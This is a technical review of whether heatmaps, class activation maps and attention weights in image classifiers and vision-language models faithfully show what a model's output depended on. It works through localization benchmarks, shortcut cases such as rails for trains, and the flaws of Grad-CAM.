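# Grounding training and internal evidence pointers in vision models: can auditors rely on them?

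## What an evidence pointer is and when it is faithful

An evidence pointer is any signal from a model that marks part of its input as the basis for an output. For models that label or describe images, the usual pointers are heatmaps, attention weights, and boxes that the model writes into its answer. We call a pointer internal if it is read from the network's activations or attention, and written if the model states it in words or coordinates. Internal pointers often appear without anyone training for them. For example, a network that has learned only to name the objects in a photograph commonly carries signals that show where those objects are. Developers can also train a model directly to attend to the evidence for its answers.

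These signals interest auditors, such as regulators, hospital review teams or a developer's own safety staff, who need to know whether a model's answer rests on acceptable grounds. A pointer may offer a quick check, and how useful that check is depends on what the pointer tracks.

### A train and its rails

Suppose a classifier correctly labels a photograph "train", and a heatmap of its evidence highlights the rails. The classifier may have used the train, in which case the heatmap is wrong. Or the heatmap may be accurate, and the classifier recognized the rails that trains nearly always stand on. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) point out in *Trustworthy Machine Learning* that nobody can tell from the heatmap alone whether the explanation method failed or exposed a bug in the classifier.

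A model can reach the right answer from the wrong evidence. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Samek and Müller, 2019) reports that a winning method in PASCAL VOC, a long-running object recognition contest, recognized trains by the presence of rails, boats by water and horses by a copyright watermark. Each of these is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the answer in the training data but that a person would not accept as evidence. Ordinary training does little to discourage shortcuts. *Improving Weakly-Supervised Object Localization By Micro-Annotation* (Kolesnikov and Lampert, 2016) argues that a label for a whole image does not contain the information needed to separate an object from something that consistently appears with it.

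An experiment on the model can settle whether a heatmap is faithful when inspection cannot. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) ran one on the horses in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. They compared a deep neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarizes local image measurements in one long vector. The two scored almost the same on horses, with average precision of 81.60% and 80.45%. For certain images, the network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's highlighted a source tag in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs carried this tag. When the researchers cut it out, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognized the horse, while the network's decision barely changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the Fisher vector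 classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse". These results showed that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag, as its heatmap had indicated.

Newer models still have this problem, though its size varies a great deal by object. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) tested vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text and produce text. Llama-3.2 recognized fire hydrants 96% of the time in street scenes and 83% of the time in unusual settings such as a warehouse. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on keyboards was 67.2 percentage points lower in images without a wrist rest than in images with one. For trains, the strongest cue that the paper's search found was a fence, and accuracy was 1.7 to 6.7 points higher with a fence in the image, depending on the model. This doesn't rule out reliance on the tracks, because the search discards any candidate cue that shares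 a word with the object's name, as "train tracks" does.

### Localization, plausibility and faithfulness

Localization means marking where an object or a piece of evidence is, and researchers score it against human annotations. The usual score is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area two regions share divided by the area they cover together. For example, a train fills a box 100 pixels wide and 40 high, or 4,000 pixels. A pointer marks a box of the same size but 20 pixels too low, so its bottom half covers the rails. The boxes share 2,000 pixels and together cover 6,000, so the IoU is 0.33. A common rule counts a pointer as correct at 0.5 or more, so this one fails even though half of it lies on the train. A pointer that marks only the front 20 pixels of the train's length, at full height, scores even lower, at 800/4,000 or 0.2.

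A pointer is plausible if it marks what its audience would expect the model to use, whether or not the model used it. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats plausibility as being convincing, regardless of whether the model was correct or the interpretation was faithful.

The standard account of faithfulness comes from research on language models. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) describe an interpretation's faithfulness as "how accurately it reflects the true reasoning process of the model". A pointer can only mark a place, so it cannot convey a reasoning process. For pointers, faithfulness therefore has a narrower meaning that is easier to test. A pointer is faithful if it marks what the model's output depended on.

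The invented train cases below show that a pointer can have one of these properties without another. In these cases, a pointer counts as localized if its IoU with the whole train is at least 0.5.

| Question to the model | Pointer marks | Output depended on | Localized | Plausible | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is this? | Rails | Rails | No | No | Yes |
| What is this? | Front of the locomotive | Rails | No | Yes | No |
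| What is this? | Whole train | Rails | Yes | Yes | No |
| Is this line electric? | Whole train | Overhead wires | Yes | No | No |
| Is this line electric? | Whole train | The train's paintwork | Yes | No | Yes |

An auditor should worry most when a model marks the whole train but used the rails to make its prediction. That marking passes a benchmark and satisfies a human reviewer, but hides the shortcut. Jacovi and Goldberg make the same point with a judge who receives a prediction of reoffending with an explanation, and assumes the explanation reflects how the model reached its prediction. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here.

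Localization scores cannot detect this. Mucsányi and colleagues explain that the score compares the pointer with an annotation, which depends on the image and the correct label but not on the model. If the model did use a region outside the object, the method with the lower localization score may explain the model better.

*Railroad is not a Train* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2021) measured how often localization maps mistake railroad for train. Class activation maps (CAMs), a widely used kind of heatmap, wrongly marked 11 railroad pixels as train for every 100 train pixels they marked correctly, and their IoU for trains was 52.9%. The paper's own method, which also trains the classifier on maps of which pixels belong to the foreground, reduced the error to 2 per 100 and raised the IoU to 78.1%. These results show a large improvement in localization, but they do not show whether the retrained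 classifier depends any less on rails when it decides that a photograph shows a train.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a test of faithfulness should use neither human judgments of an explanation's quality nor human-provided correct answers, because both measure plausibility. They also argue that an explanation can be useful without being faithful. For example, a system could highlight random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with these highlights than without them, but would learn nothing from them about how the model reached its answers.

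What a proper test should look like is less settled. Jacovi and Goldberg found no consistent formal definition in the literature and traced the existing tests to three assumptions, which they set out without endorsing:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and the parts contribute independently.

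The two horse classifiers agree on many ordinary test photographs, and only an edited image reveals that they reached their answers differently. In the first assumption, "the same predictions" therefore has to mean the same predictions on every input, which no test set can establish. Heatmaps depend on the assumption that parts of the image contribute independently, which can also fail. If either the train or the rails would be enough for the answer "train", deleting just one of them doesn't change the answer, and the size of each one's contribution depends on whether the other is present.

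*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on such methods, still starts from Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of faithfulness. But it describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, because the available tests rest on different assumptions and their conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

### Feature maps, visual tokens and attention

Internal pointers come from two kinds of architecture. The older is the convolutional network, which slides small filters over an image to build feature maps. Each feature map is a grid of numbers recording how strongly the network detects one learned pattern at each position. *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020) describes how the classifiers behind CAMs use these maps. The network averages each map over all positions, then scores a class with a weighted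 sum of the averages. A CAM applies the same weights to the maps without averaging them, so it keeps the positional information.

A position in a feature map corresponds only roughly to a position in the photograph. Each entry depends on a patch of the input, often a large one, so a bright spot over the rails may come partly from the wheels above them. Mucsányi and colleagues caution that enlarging the map to the size of the image does not align it exactly with the pixels that influenced it.

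A VLM cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a vector, called a visual token. An image of 336 × 336 pixels, cut into patches of 14 × 14 pixels, yields 24 × 24, or 576, visual tokens. A vision encoder processes these tokens, and in the common design the language model then receives the results alongside the tokens of the user's question.

Information moves between tokens through attention heads. An attention head computes, for each token, how much to draw from each other token it can see. It derives three vectors from every token: a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. The weight that token *i* gives to token *j* is

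aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d)

where *d* is the length of the query and key vectors and the sum runs over all the tokens that token *i* can see. The weights are positive and add up to 1. The head then adds to token *i* the quantity

oᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ W vⱼ

where *W* is a matrix of learned numbers. An attention map is a picture of the weights aᵢⱼ for one token, often the last one before the answer, spread over the patches of the image.

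The formula shows why a weight doesn't measure a contribution. Token *i* receives the weight multiplied by W vⱼ from token *j*, but the map shows only the weight. Suppose a head gives a rail patch a weight of 0.6 and a locomotive patch a weight of 0.1. If the rail patch's vector, at full weight, would raise the score for "train" by 0.1 and the locomotive patch's by 2, their contributions are 0.06 and 0.20. The map highlights the rails even though the locomotive adds more than three times as much to the score.

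Two problems remain even when the sizes of the vectors are known. The vision encoder has usually mixed information from other patches into a visual token before the language model attends to it, so the token at the rails may carry a good deal of information about the train. Each head is also one of many across many layers, and later computation can amplify its output, cancel it or leave it unused. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that some researchers had regarded attention as inherently interpretable before later papers cast doubt on its faithfulness. They advise checking claims of inherent interpretability like any other claim.

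### What an auditor needs from a pointer

Before relying on a pointer, an auditor needs to know that the marked region mattered to the output, that nothing important was left unmarked, and that both hold on unusual inputs and after further training.

Two kinds of experiment can help show whether the marked region affected the output. A necessity test removes a region or a component of the model and measures how much worse the output gets, compared with matched controls such as removing an equally large region elsewhere. A steering test forces attention heads to attend to a chosen region and measures whether the output changes accordingly. Both tests can mislead. Blanking out part of an image can introduce a new cue, and if either the train or the rails is enough for the model to give the same answer, removing only one will wrongly suggest that the model didn't use it.

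The unmarked part of the image is therefore just as important. A natural check is to keep only the marked region, or remove everything the pointer ranks low, and see whether the answer changes. Hosseini and colleagues measured how much the surroundings alone can affect an answer. They deleted the visual tokens that covered an object before the encoder processed them, then asked the model whether the object was there. On COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, Qwen2-VL still answered yes for 35.3% of the images with the most of a telltale cue and 15.1% of those with the least. The rate on a completely black image was 5.5%. The researchers think the strangeness of the edited images probably inflates these figures, but the gap between the first two suggests that the surroundings influenced the answers. A pointer that outlined only the object would have missed that influence.

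Unusual inputs matter because shortcuts cause few visible errors on ordinary ones. The Fisher vector classifier that Lapuschkin and colleagues studied relied on water to recognize boats, and it scored respectably on the benchmark. Given a shipwreck on dry land, it answered "aeroplane". A pointer validated on boats at sea might have looked faithful, since the boat and the water are close together in those images. Jacovi and Goldberg think strict faithfulness is probably out of reach for any method, and propose asking instead how faithful a method is for a given model, task and region of the input space. A validation result therefore applies only to the models, tasks and inputs it covered, and these may not include the cases that prompted the audit.

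Further training can break a pointer without changing the model's answers. In work that Jacovi and Goldberg discuss, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained models to mimic an original model's predictions while producing different attention-based explanations. They did this deliberately, so the result does not show that routine updates have the same effect. But because unchanged answers don't guarantee an unchanged pointer, an auditor who validated a pointer on one version of a model would have to test it again on the next.

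## Class activation maps and localization from image labels alone

*Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) introduced class activation maps, which show how a network trained only on labels can mark locations. They remain the usual baseline for weakly supervised localization, learning to locate objects from image-level labels without boxes or masks.

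### From a class score to a map

The last feature maps of a convolutional classifier are grids of *N* cells each. Write fₖ(x, y) for the value of map *k* at position (x, y). In symbols, the averaging and weighting described earlier become three steps:

1. Global average pooling gives Fₖ = (1/N) Σ fₖ(x, y), where the sum runs over all positions.
2. A linear layer gives the class score S = Σₖ wₖFₖ + b, where wₖ is the learned weight of map *k* for the class and *b* is a constant, the bias.
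3. The CAM is M(x, y) = Σₖ wₖ fₖ(x, y).

Putting the formula for Fₖ into the score and swapping the order of the two sums gives

S = (1/N) Σ M(x, y) + b

The average of the map therefore equals the class score, apart from the bias. Zhou and colleagues use sums instead of averages and set the bias to zero, which changes only the scale. Each cell contributes exactly its value divided by *N* to the score.

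For example, a row of four cells might have two feature maps, (8, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 4, 4, 0), with weights 1 and 0.5. The CAM is then (8, 2, 2, 0). Both feature maps average 2, so with no bias the score is 1 × 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 3, which is also the average of the CAM. The first cell accounts for two thirds of the score.

This breakdown stops at the last feature maps, whose cells match places in the photograph only roughly. It also covers one class at a time, whereas the predicted label depends on which class scores highest. A cell can have a high value because of features that several similar classes share. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) reviews 57 papers on CAM-style methods. One of these methods, Finer-CAM, instead maps the difference between the scores of two similar classes.

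### Grad-CAM

The derivation works only if global average pooling and a single linear layer follow the last feature maps. Many networks had different final layers, so Zhou and colleagues replaced those of AlexNet, VGGnet and GoogLeNet with the layers they needed and retrained the networks. In most cases this lowered classification accuracy by 1 to 2 percentage points. An auditor who did the same would get a map of the modified network, which may use different evidence from the deployed one.

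Grad-CAM, which appeared in 2017, removes this requirement. It replaces the weight wₖ with an average gradient:

αₖ = (1/N) Σ ∂S/∂fₖ(x, y)

G(x, y) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ fₖ(x, y))

The gradient ∂S/∂fₖ(x, y) measures how fast the score rises when the value in one cell rises slightly. Taking the maximum with zero removes cells that count against the class.

In a network with average pooling and one linear layer, each gradient is wₖ/N, so Grad-CAM gives the same picture as CAM. For the row of four cells, the two values of αₖ are 0.25 and 0.125, and the map is (2, 0.5, 0.5, 0), which is the CAM divided by four. The gradient also exists when many layers lie between the feature maps and the score, so Grad-CAM works on an ordinary network without changing its layers or weights. The score doesn't have to belong to a class, as Eshghi and colleagues note, and can instead be that of a caption or of an answer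 to a question about the image.

When more complicated layers follow the feature maps, however, the average of the Grad-CAM map need not equal the score. Gradients also describe only the effects of small changes. Suppose a later layer caps one feature map's contribution at 1, and that feature map's average is already 2. The gradient is zero, so Grad-CAM leaves the feature map out, although deleting it would lower the score by 1. Eshghi and colleagues list this saturation and the coarse grid among Grad-CAM's recurring weaknesses. Grad-CAM can also highlight regions that the network did not use.

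### Turning a map into a box

Scoring localization requires a definite region, which means choosing a minimum value for a cell to be included. Zhou and colleagues kept everything above 20% of the map's maximum and drew a box around the largest connected area.

The choice of threshold can change the IoU a great deal. Suppose the CAM for the row is (8, 2, 2, 0) and the object fills the first three cells. A threshold at 50% of the maximum keeps only the first cell, for an IoU of 1/3, while a threshold at 20% keeps all three, for an IoU of 1. If the object filled only the first cell, the two IoUs would be swapped. The map is the same in both cases, so choosing the right threshold takes some knowledge of where objects are.

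Zhou and colleagues tested their boxes on ILSVRC, a contest based on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. A method could make five guesses per image and succeeded if at least one had both the right label and an accurate box. With the 20% rule, their version of GoogLeNet failed on 42.9% of the test images. They reduced this to 37.1% by taking a tight and a loose box for each of the two most likely classes and a loose box for the third. When trained with boxes, AlexNet failed on 34.2% and GoogLeNet on 26.7%.

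Coming so close to AlexNet without training on any bounding boxes was a striking result. But the researchers chose the tight-and-loose rule because it improved results on validation images, and measuring those results requires bounding boxes. Location labels therefore helped tune the best figure in the original CAM paper.

### Why maps miss parts of objects and include context

Classification training rewards the right label, whichever cues produce it. *Hide-and-Seek* (Singh, Yu and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a dog, whose face is usually enough to identify it. Training therefore gives the network little reason to respond to the legs or tail. The original CAMs had the same bias toward distinctive parts, highlighting the heads of hens and the plates of barbells.

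The pooling step can narrow the map further. *CAM Back Again* (Yasuki and Taki, 2024) explains that a feature map active in only a small area has a low average, so it needs a large weight to affect the score. For example, a map with the value 8 in one cell out of four averages 2, while a map with 8 in three cells averages 6. To contribute as much to the score, the narrow map needs three times the weight, which makes its one active cell three times as high in the CAM as each active cell of the wider map. Training tends to give these narrow maps large weights when they pick out a detail that helps identify the class.

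Negative weights can narrow the map further. If we add a third feature map, (0, 2, 2, 0), with weight −0.5 to the example, the CAM becomes (8, 1, 1, 0), and only the first cell passes, even at the 20% threshold.

Average pooling still does better than maximum pooling, which keeps only each map's highest value and so doesn't encourage the network to respond to a second part of the object. On ILSVRC's validation images, Zhou and colleagues measured an error of 43.0% with average pooling and 45.3% with maximum pooling. Average pooling encourages the network to respond to every part that helps identify the class, but not to parts that don't help.

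Maps also spread onto background that often appears with the object. Kolesnikov and Lampert point out that image labels cannot separate an object from things that always appear with it, and Choe and colleagues make this precise. They consider an ideal model that gives, for each kind of patch, the exact probability that the image's label is "duck". Marking every patch above some threshold outlines the duck correctly only if each kind of duck patch scores at least as high as each kind of background patch.

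Suppose that 70% of the water patches in a dataset come from duck photographs, but only 50% of the patches with webbed feet do, because geese have them too. Any threshold low enough to include the feet will also include the water. A better network would not help, since these probabilities are already exact. Adding enough lake photographs without ducks to double the number of water patches could help, because it would lower the figure for water to 35%, below the 50% for feet.

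*Combinational Class Activation Maps for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2019) describes the same problem in real maps. Methods meant to cover more of an object tended to mark the woods around birds and the ocean around ships.

### Methods that widen the map

Between 2017 and 2019, researchers proposed several ways to make the map cover more of the object. During training, most of these methods hide the part of the object that is most useful for classifying it, so the network has to learn to use other parts.

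Hide-and-Seek hides random parts of each training image. In their example, Singh and colleagues divide a 224 × 224 pixel image into 16 squares and hide each one with probability 0.5. The pattern changes every time the image is used in training. If a dog's face fits inside one square, the network has to recognize the dog without it about half the time. They fill the hidden squares with the dataset's average colour, which keeps the first layer's typical response close to its response on complete images. Singh and colleagues report that localization accuracy on ILSVRC rose from 54.90% to 58.75%. They argue that hiding squares only at test time has no significant effect because the network has already learned to rely on the face.

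ACoL (adversarial complementary learning) gives the network two classification heads. During training, it uses the CAM of one head to find the highest-scoring region and erases that region from an internal feature map, so the other head has to classify the image from what remains. ADL, an attention-based dropout layer, needs no extra head. At each training step it either erases the high-scoring region or strengthens it, and the strengthening helps preserve classification accuracy. CutMix pastes a patch from one training image into another and mixes their labels, so an image with a cat pasted over part of a dog counts partly as each.

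Hiding a dog's face makes every other cue more useful for classifying the image, including the grass it stands on as well as its tail. Yang and colleagues observe that erasing methods often highlight background when an image has few distinctive parts. Their method starts with the map of the most likely class. One version subtracts the maps of the ten least likely classes, which tend to highlight background. The subtraction gives cleaner outlines, but the resulting map no longer shows how much each location contributes to a single class's score.

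### The 2020 re-evaluation

Over these years, the best reported accuracy for getting both the label and the box right rose quickly, from 43.6% to 48.7% on ImageNet and from 49.4% to 62.3% on CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species. *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020) argued that this progress was illusory.

Their main objection was that researchers had used location labels to tune the settings the new methods added, such as how much of the image to erase. Some had compared settings on the test images. Image labels alone may not determine where an object is, and this tuning had supplied the missing information.

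The choice of threshold alone could produce an apparent gain. Suppose an erasing method changes the CAM in the example from (8, 2, 2, 0) to (8, 5, 5, 0). At a fixed threshold of 50%, the IoU rises from 1/3 to 1. But the original map already reached 1 at a threshold of 20%, and both maps rank the cells in the same order. Choe and colleagues found that the best threshold varied widely between datasets and architectures, while scores that didn't depend on a fixed threshold differed little between methods.

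In an extended version of the paper, they gave every method equal resources: 30 random combinations of settings on each of three network architectures, using location labels for 10 images per class on ImageNet, 5 on CUB and 25 on OpenImages, a third dataset with pixel-level masks. The ImageNet scores are the percentage of images with an accurate box, averaged over IoU requirements of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The other two columns compare the map with a mask, pixel by pixel, across all thresholds. Rows with a plus or minus sign give the difference from CAM in percentage points.

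| Method | ImageNet | CUB | OpenImages | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 62.4 | 70.8 | 60.5 | 64.5 |
| Hide-and-Seek | +0.2 | −1.9 | −2.4 | −1.4 |
| ACoL | −1.2 | −5.5 | −4.2 | −3.7 |
| ADL | −0.7 | −1.2 | −3.3 | −1.8 |
| CutMix | −0.2 | −1.0 | −0.4 | −0.5 |
| Few-shot baseline | 65.6 | 85.0 | 66.4 | 72.3 |
| Blob at the image's centre | 48.9 | 55.9 | 46.7 | 50.5 |

None of the later methods beat CAM on average, though some did on particular combinations of dataset and architecture. Hide-and-Seek, for instance, gained 3.5 points on CUB with one architecture but lost 4.2 and 4.9 points with the other two. With a different way of rescaling the maps, CutMix beat CAM by 0.2 points overall.

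The equal budget may also have been unfair to methods that need longer training. ADL's original paper reports 52.4% on CUB with the VGG architecture, with both label and box correct. Choe and colleagues got 39.2%, which they attribute to their shorter training. Their results therefore show no clear improvement over CAM under equal conditions, but they don't rule out that these methods can help.

Part of the earlier progress had come from better classification. Hide-and-Seek and ACoL raised average classification accuracy by 2.8 and 2.3 points in the same experiments. The usual benchmark counts an image as correct only if both the label and the box are right, so a better classifier gets a higher localization score even if its maps are no better.

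The few-shot baseline is a simple network that Choe and colleagues trained to separate foreground from background, using the same location labels that the other methods used only for tuning. It beat the best of those methods in eight of the nine combinations of dataset and architecture. The gap on CUB is large partly because every image there shows a bird, so 5 images per species amount to 1,000 labelled birds. Still, anyone with enough location labels to tune a CAM-based localizer would probably do better to train on them directly.

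### Localization in 2025 and 2026

*Region-CAM* (Cai, 2025) reports that the regions highlighted by many CAMs still often miss part of the object and don't follow its edges. Its method gets both the label and the box right on 51.7% of ILSVRC validation images, 4.5 points more than LayerCAM, an earlier refinement. *Beyond Softmax* (2025) adds a second output branch that scores each class independently of the others. This generally improves localization but slightly worsens it in some Grad-CAM settings.

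Changing the underlying network has had a larger effect. Yasuki and Taki applied plain CAM to RepLKNet, a convolutional network with very large filters, and found an accurate box for 90.99% of the CUB images, compared with 73.2% for CAM on the older ResNet. They attribute the improvement mainly to better feature maps, many of which cover the whole bird. Training on labels therefore does not always produce a narrow map.

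Other recent methods get their outlines from a separately trained model. *Pro2SAM* (2025) prompts SAM, a general-purpose segmentation model, to outline the object. *TriLite* (Sabaghi and Oramas, 2026) starts from DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on 142 million unlabeled images, and keeps its weights frozen. It adds a small module that divides the image into foreground, background and an ambiguous remainder. Training rewards the module when the class is recognizable from the foreground and penalizes it when the class is recognizable from the background. A separate linear layer predicts the label.

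TriLite finds an accurate box for 77.9% of ImageNet images and 98.5% of CUB images when the correct class is given. The original CAM on the VGG-16 network scored 59.0% and 55.1%. GenPromp, the closest competitor on ImageNet, reached 75.0% with about a billion parameters. Much of TriLite's advantage comes from DINOv2, since the same module scored 71.7% on ImageNet with a similar transformer trained on ImageNet's labels. Context also remains a difficulty. Sabaghi and Oramas show images of basketballs, skis and pots in which the map covers large parts of the surroundings.

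### When a wider map is less faithful

Localization benchmarks reward a map for covering the whole object, while an auditor needs to see only what the model used.

The CAM (8, 2, 2, 0) accounts for the example's score exactly. A method that changed it to (4, 4, 4, 0) would keep the same average and outline the three-cell object at any threshold, but it would attribute only a third of the score to the first cell, which contributed two thirds. If the object were a train in the first two cells and the third cell showed rails, a good localizer would set the third cell to zero, and the map would omit a sixth of the score.

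How much this matters depends on how a method widens the map. Hide-and-Seek, ACoL, ADL and CutMix all change the classifier's training. If the new classifier uses more of the object, the wider map is accurate for that classifier. But it isn't reliable evidence about a classifier already in service that was trained without the method.

Other methods change the map but not the classifier, which is riskier for an audit. Eshghi and colleagues warn that when SAM improves a map, the map partly reflects what SAM has learned about segmentation. They want papers to report every such outside source. In TriLite, the map and the label come from separate branches, so the label could depend on the rails while the map outlines the train. TriLite's maps are also not class-specific.

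Yasuki and Taki got their best result on CUB, accurate boxes for 93.6% of the images, by mapping the first principal component of RepLKNet's feature maps, which is the single pattern that accounts for the most variation in them. This map outlines the bird better than the CAM does, but the calculation doesn't use the class weights, so the map doesn't show which cells raised the score for the predicted species.

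Developers who have bounding boxes can also train the classifier on them. Liang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of doing this on CUB in *Spatial Supervision Without Attribution Optimization*. Training the CAM itself to match the boxes raised the localization score of the Grad-CAM maps from 58.4% to 76.9%, but lowered classification accuracy from 74.9% to 73.7%. Training a gate that weights the features by position before classification, with the Grad-CAM map kept out of the training objective, raised the localization score to 71.5% and left accuracy almost unchanged.

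Most of that gain remained when the label no longer depended on the gate, but only about a tenth remained when the researchers froze the rest of the network. The boxes had therefore changed the features the classifier uses. For an auditor, a map that improves this way is more informative than one trained to match the boxes, though its score still measures overlap with the bird.

The case that coverage and faithfulness conflict rests more on arguments like these than on direct measurement, and a map can have both. Eshghi and colleagues describe a comparison in which LayerCAM and Poly-CAM, which use several layers to draw finer maps, did well on tests that delete or restore the highlighted pixels. Until someone runs such a test on the model being audited, plain CAM is the safer choice if the network has the architecture it requires, because its values add up to the score.

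## How class activation maps misreport what a model used

The values in a plain CAM add up to the class score because the final layer gives each feature map a single weight that applies at every position. In some networks, the later layers weight the same feature map differently at different positions. Grad-CAM still produces a map for such a network, but the map can mark positions that had no effect on the score.

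### One coefficient for a whole feature map

Suppose a network's last convolutional layer has one feature map with two cells, both with the value 4. The next layer gives the first cell a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 0, so the score is 4 and comes entirely from the first cell. The gradients equal these weights, (1, 0). Grad-CAM averages them to 0.5, multiplies the whole feature map by that average and gets (2, 2). The second cell looks as important as the first, although changing its value would not affect the score.

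Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, traced this error to the averaging step. Their alternative, HiResCAM, multiplies each cell by its own gradient:

H(x, y) = max(0, Σₖ fₖ(x, y) · ∂S/∂fₖ(x, y))

In the example this gives (4, 0), which is what each cell contributed.

Averaging gradients can also hide evidence against a class. Suppose two cells each have an activation of 4, with weights of 3 and −1, so the score is 12 − 4 = 8. The average gradient is 1, so Grad-CAM returns (4, 4), and both cells appear to support the class equally. HiResCAM computes 12 and −4, then sets the negative value to zero.

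The final layers determine whether a network has this problem. If it ends in global average pooling and one linear layer, the weights cannot vary by position, and CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM all produce the same map at the last convolutional layer. ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets have this design, and *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) describes global average pooling as widespread in modern classifiers. VGG networks usually end in several fully connected layers instead.

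Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM marks only locations that raised the score, but the proof applies only to the last convolutional layer of networks with a single fully connected layer after it. When more layers follow, saturation can make HiResCAM miss evidence, as it can with Grad-CAM.

Draelos and Carin compared Grad-CAM with HiResCAM on photographs from PASCAL VOC, using a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121 altered to end in one fully connected layer without pooling. For these networks, HiResCAM gives the exact contribution of each location to the class score, so it served as the reference and its own error was zero by definition. In all 20 object classes, Grad-CAM's maps differed from the locations the networks had used.

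They then showed crowd workers 250 pairs of maps without saying which method had produced each map. For most classes, the workers more often judged the Grad-CAM map to be bigger and more focused on the object. For trains, the workers judged Grad-CAM more focused in 62% of comparisons and HiResCAM in 16%. Grad-CAM also had higher localization scores, with an average IoU of 31.8% against HiResCAM's 29.1% on the ResNet and 29.4% against 28.9% on the DenseNet. Someone who chose between the methods by eye or by IoU would therefore pick Grad-CAM, even though it misreports the model's calculation.

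The error can also make a sound model look bad. Draelos and Carin give examples from a network that predicts lung abnormalities in chest CT scans. Grad-CAM highlights the heart and the body wall, while HiResCAM highlights the lungs for the same network and scan. A hospital reviewer who saw only the Grad-CAM map might reject the model for using the wrong organ. Draelos and Carin picked these scans as illustrations, so we can't tell from them how often this happens.

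### A network that cannot use part of the image

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested the flaw on networks with no access to part of the image. They start with a theorem about a small untrained network with one convolutional layer, a pooling step and one linear layer. The weights for the lower half of the feature maps are zero, and the filters and remaining weights are random numbers centred on zero. With more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM value is positive wherever the image isn't black, including in the lower half.

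This result is largely due to the last step of Grad-CAM, which replaces negative values with zero. In an untrained network of this kind, the weighted sum in a cell is as likely to be negative as positive, so this step makes the average positive. A trained network might behave differently, so the researchers also built a realistic trained network.

Researchers modified VGG16, a standard classifier, so that its last feature maps had 14 rows, and permanently set to zero all the weights connecting the bottom nine rows to the next layer. The top five rows still draw on pixels well below them, because each convolution mixes in neighbouring positions. Only the bottom 54 of the image's 224 pixel rows, or 24% of its area, cannot affect the output. After training on ImageNet, the network labelled 66.5% of validation images correctly, compared with 71.5% for an otherwise identical network that kept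 all its weights.

Two test sets contain 100 images each, and every image shows an animal in the blocked strip and another of the same kind above it. STACK-MIX joins the top of one ImageNet photograph to the bottom of another. The STACK-GEN images are generated pictures of one animal stacked on another, and they look more natural.

The researchers measured each map's strength in the blocked strip relative to its strength overall, where strength is the square root of the sum of squared values. A map with nothing in the strip scores 0, and a uniformly bright map scores 49.

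| Method | Weight for each feature map | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | A separate gradient for each cell | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ScoreCAM | Class score when the feature map masks the image | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| AblationCAM | Drop in score when the feature map is deleted | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Grad-CAM | Average gradient | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGradCAM | Average gradient, counting active cells more | 23.8 | 22.8 |
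| Grad-CAM++ | Average of positive gradients, with higher-order corrections | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Opti-CAM | Whatever maximizes the score of the masked image | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| EigenCAM | Main pattern in the feature maps, for no particular class | 51.7 | 55.8 |

Every method with one coefficient per feature map marked the blocked strip, including those that avoid gradients. AblationCAM, for example, measures the actual effect of deleting a feature map. In the two-cell example, deleting the map removes the whole score, so AblationCAM gives it a coefficient of 1 and returns (4, 4). The coefficient correctly reflects how much the feature map matters, but it doesn't show which cell mattered.

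The flaw is easy to see in these test images because the animal in the strip activates the same feature maps as the animal above it. In an ordinary network, few weights are exactly zero, and the distortion will often be smaller.

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, found the same failure in a different setup. They arranged four photographs in a grid and rebuilt the network's final layers so that each class score could draw on only one photograph. Two photographs showed the same class, and Grad-CAM marked both, although only one could affect the score. Other methods that use one coefficient per feature map did the same, but LayerCAM, which works cell by cell, did not. Auditors should therefore be most wary of Grad-CAM when an image contains several similar objects and the network's final layers treat positions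 differently.

### When a cell's position differs from its evidence

HiResCAM had a perfect score in the table, but its map omitted part of the image that could affect the label. The bottom nine rows of the feature maps had no weight, so the enlarged map was blank over the lower 61% of the image. Only the bottom 24% of the image could not affect the label. The map could never highlight the 37% in between, and any influence that region had appeared higher in the image.

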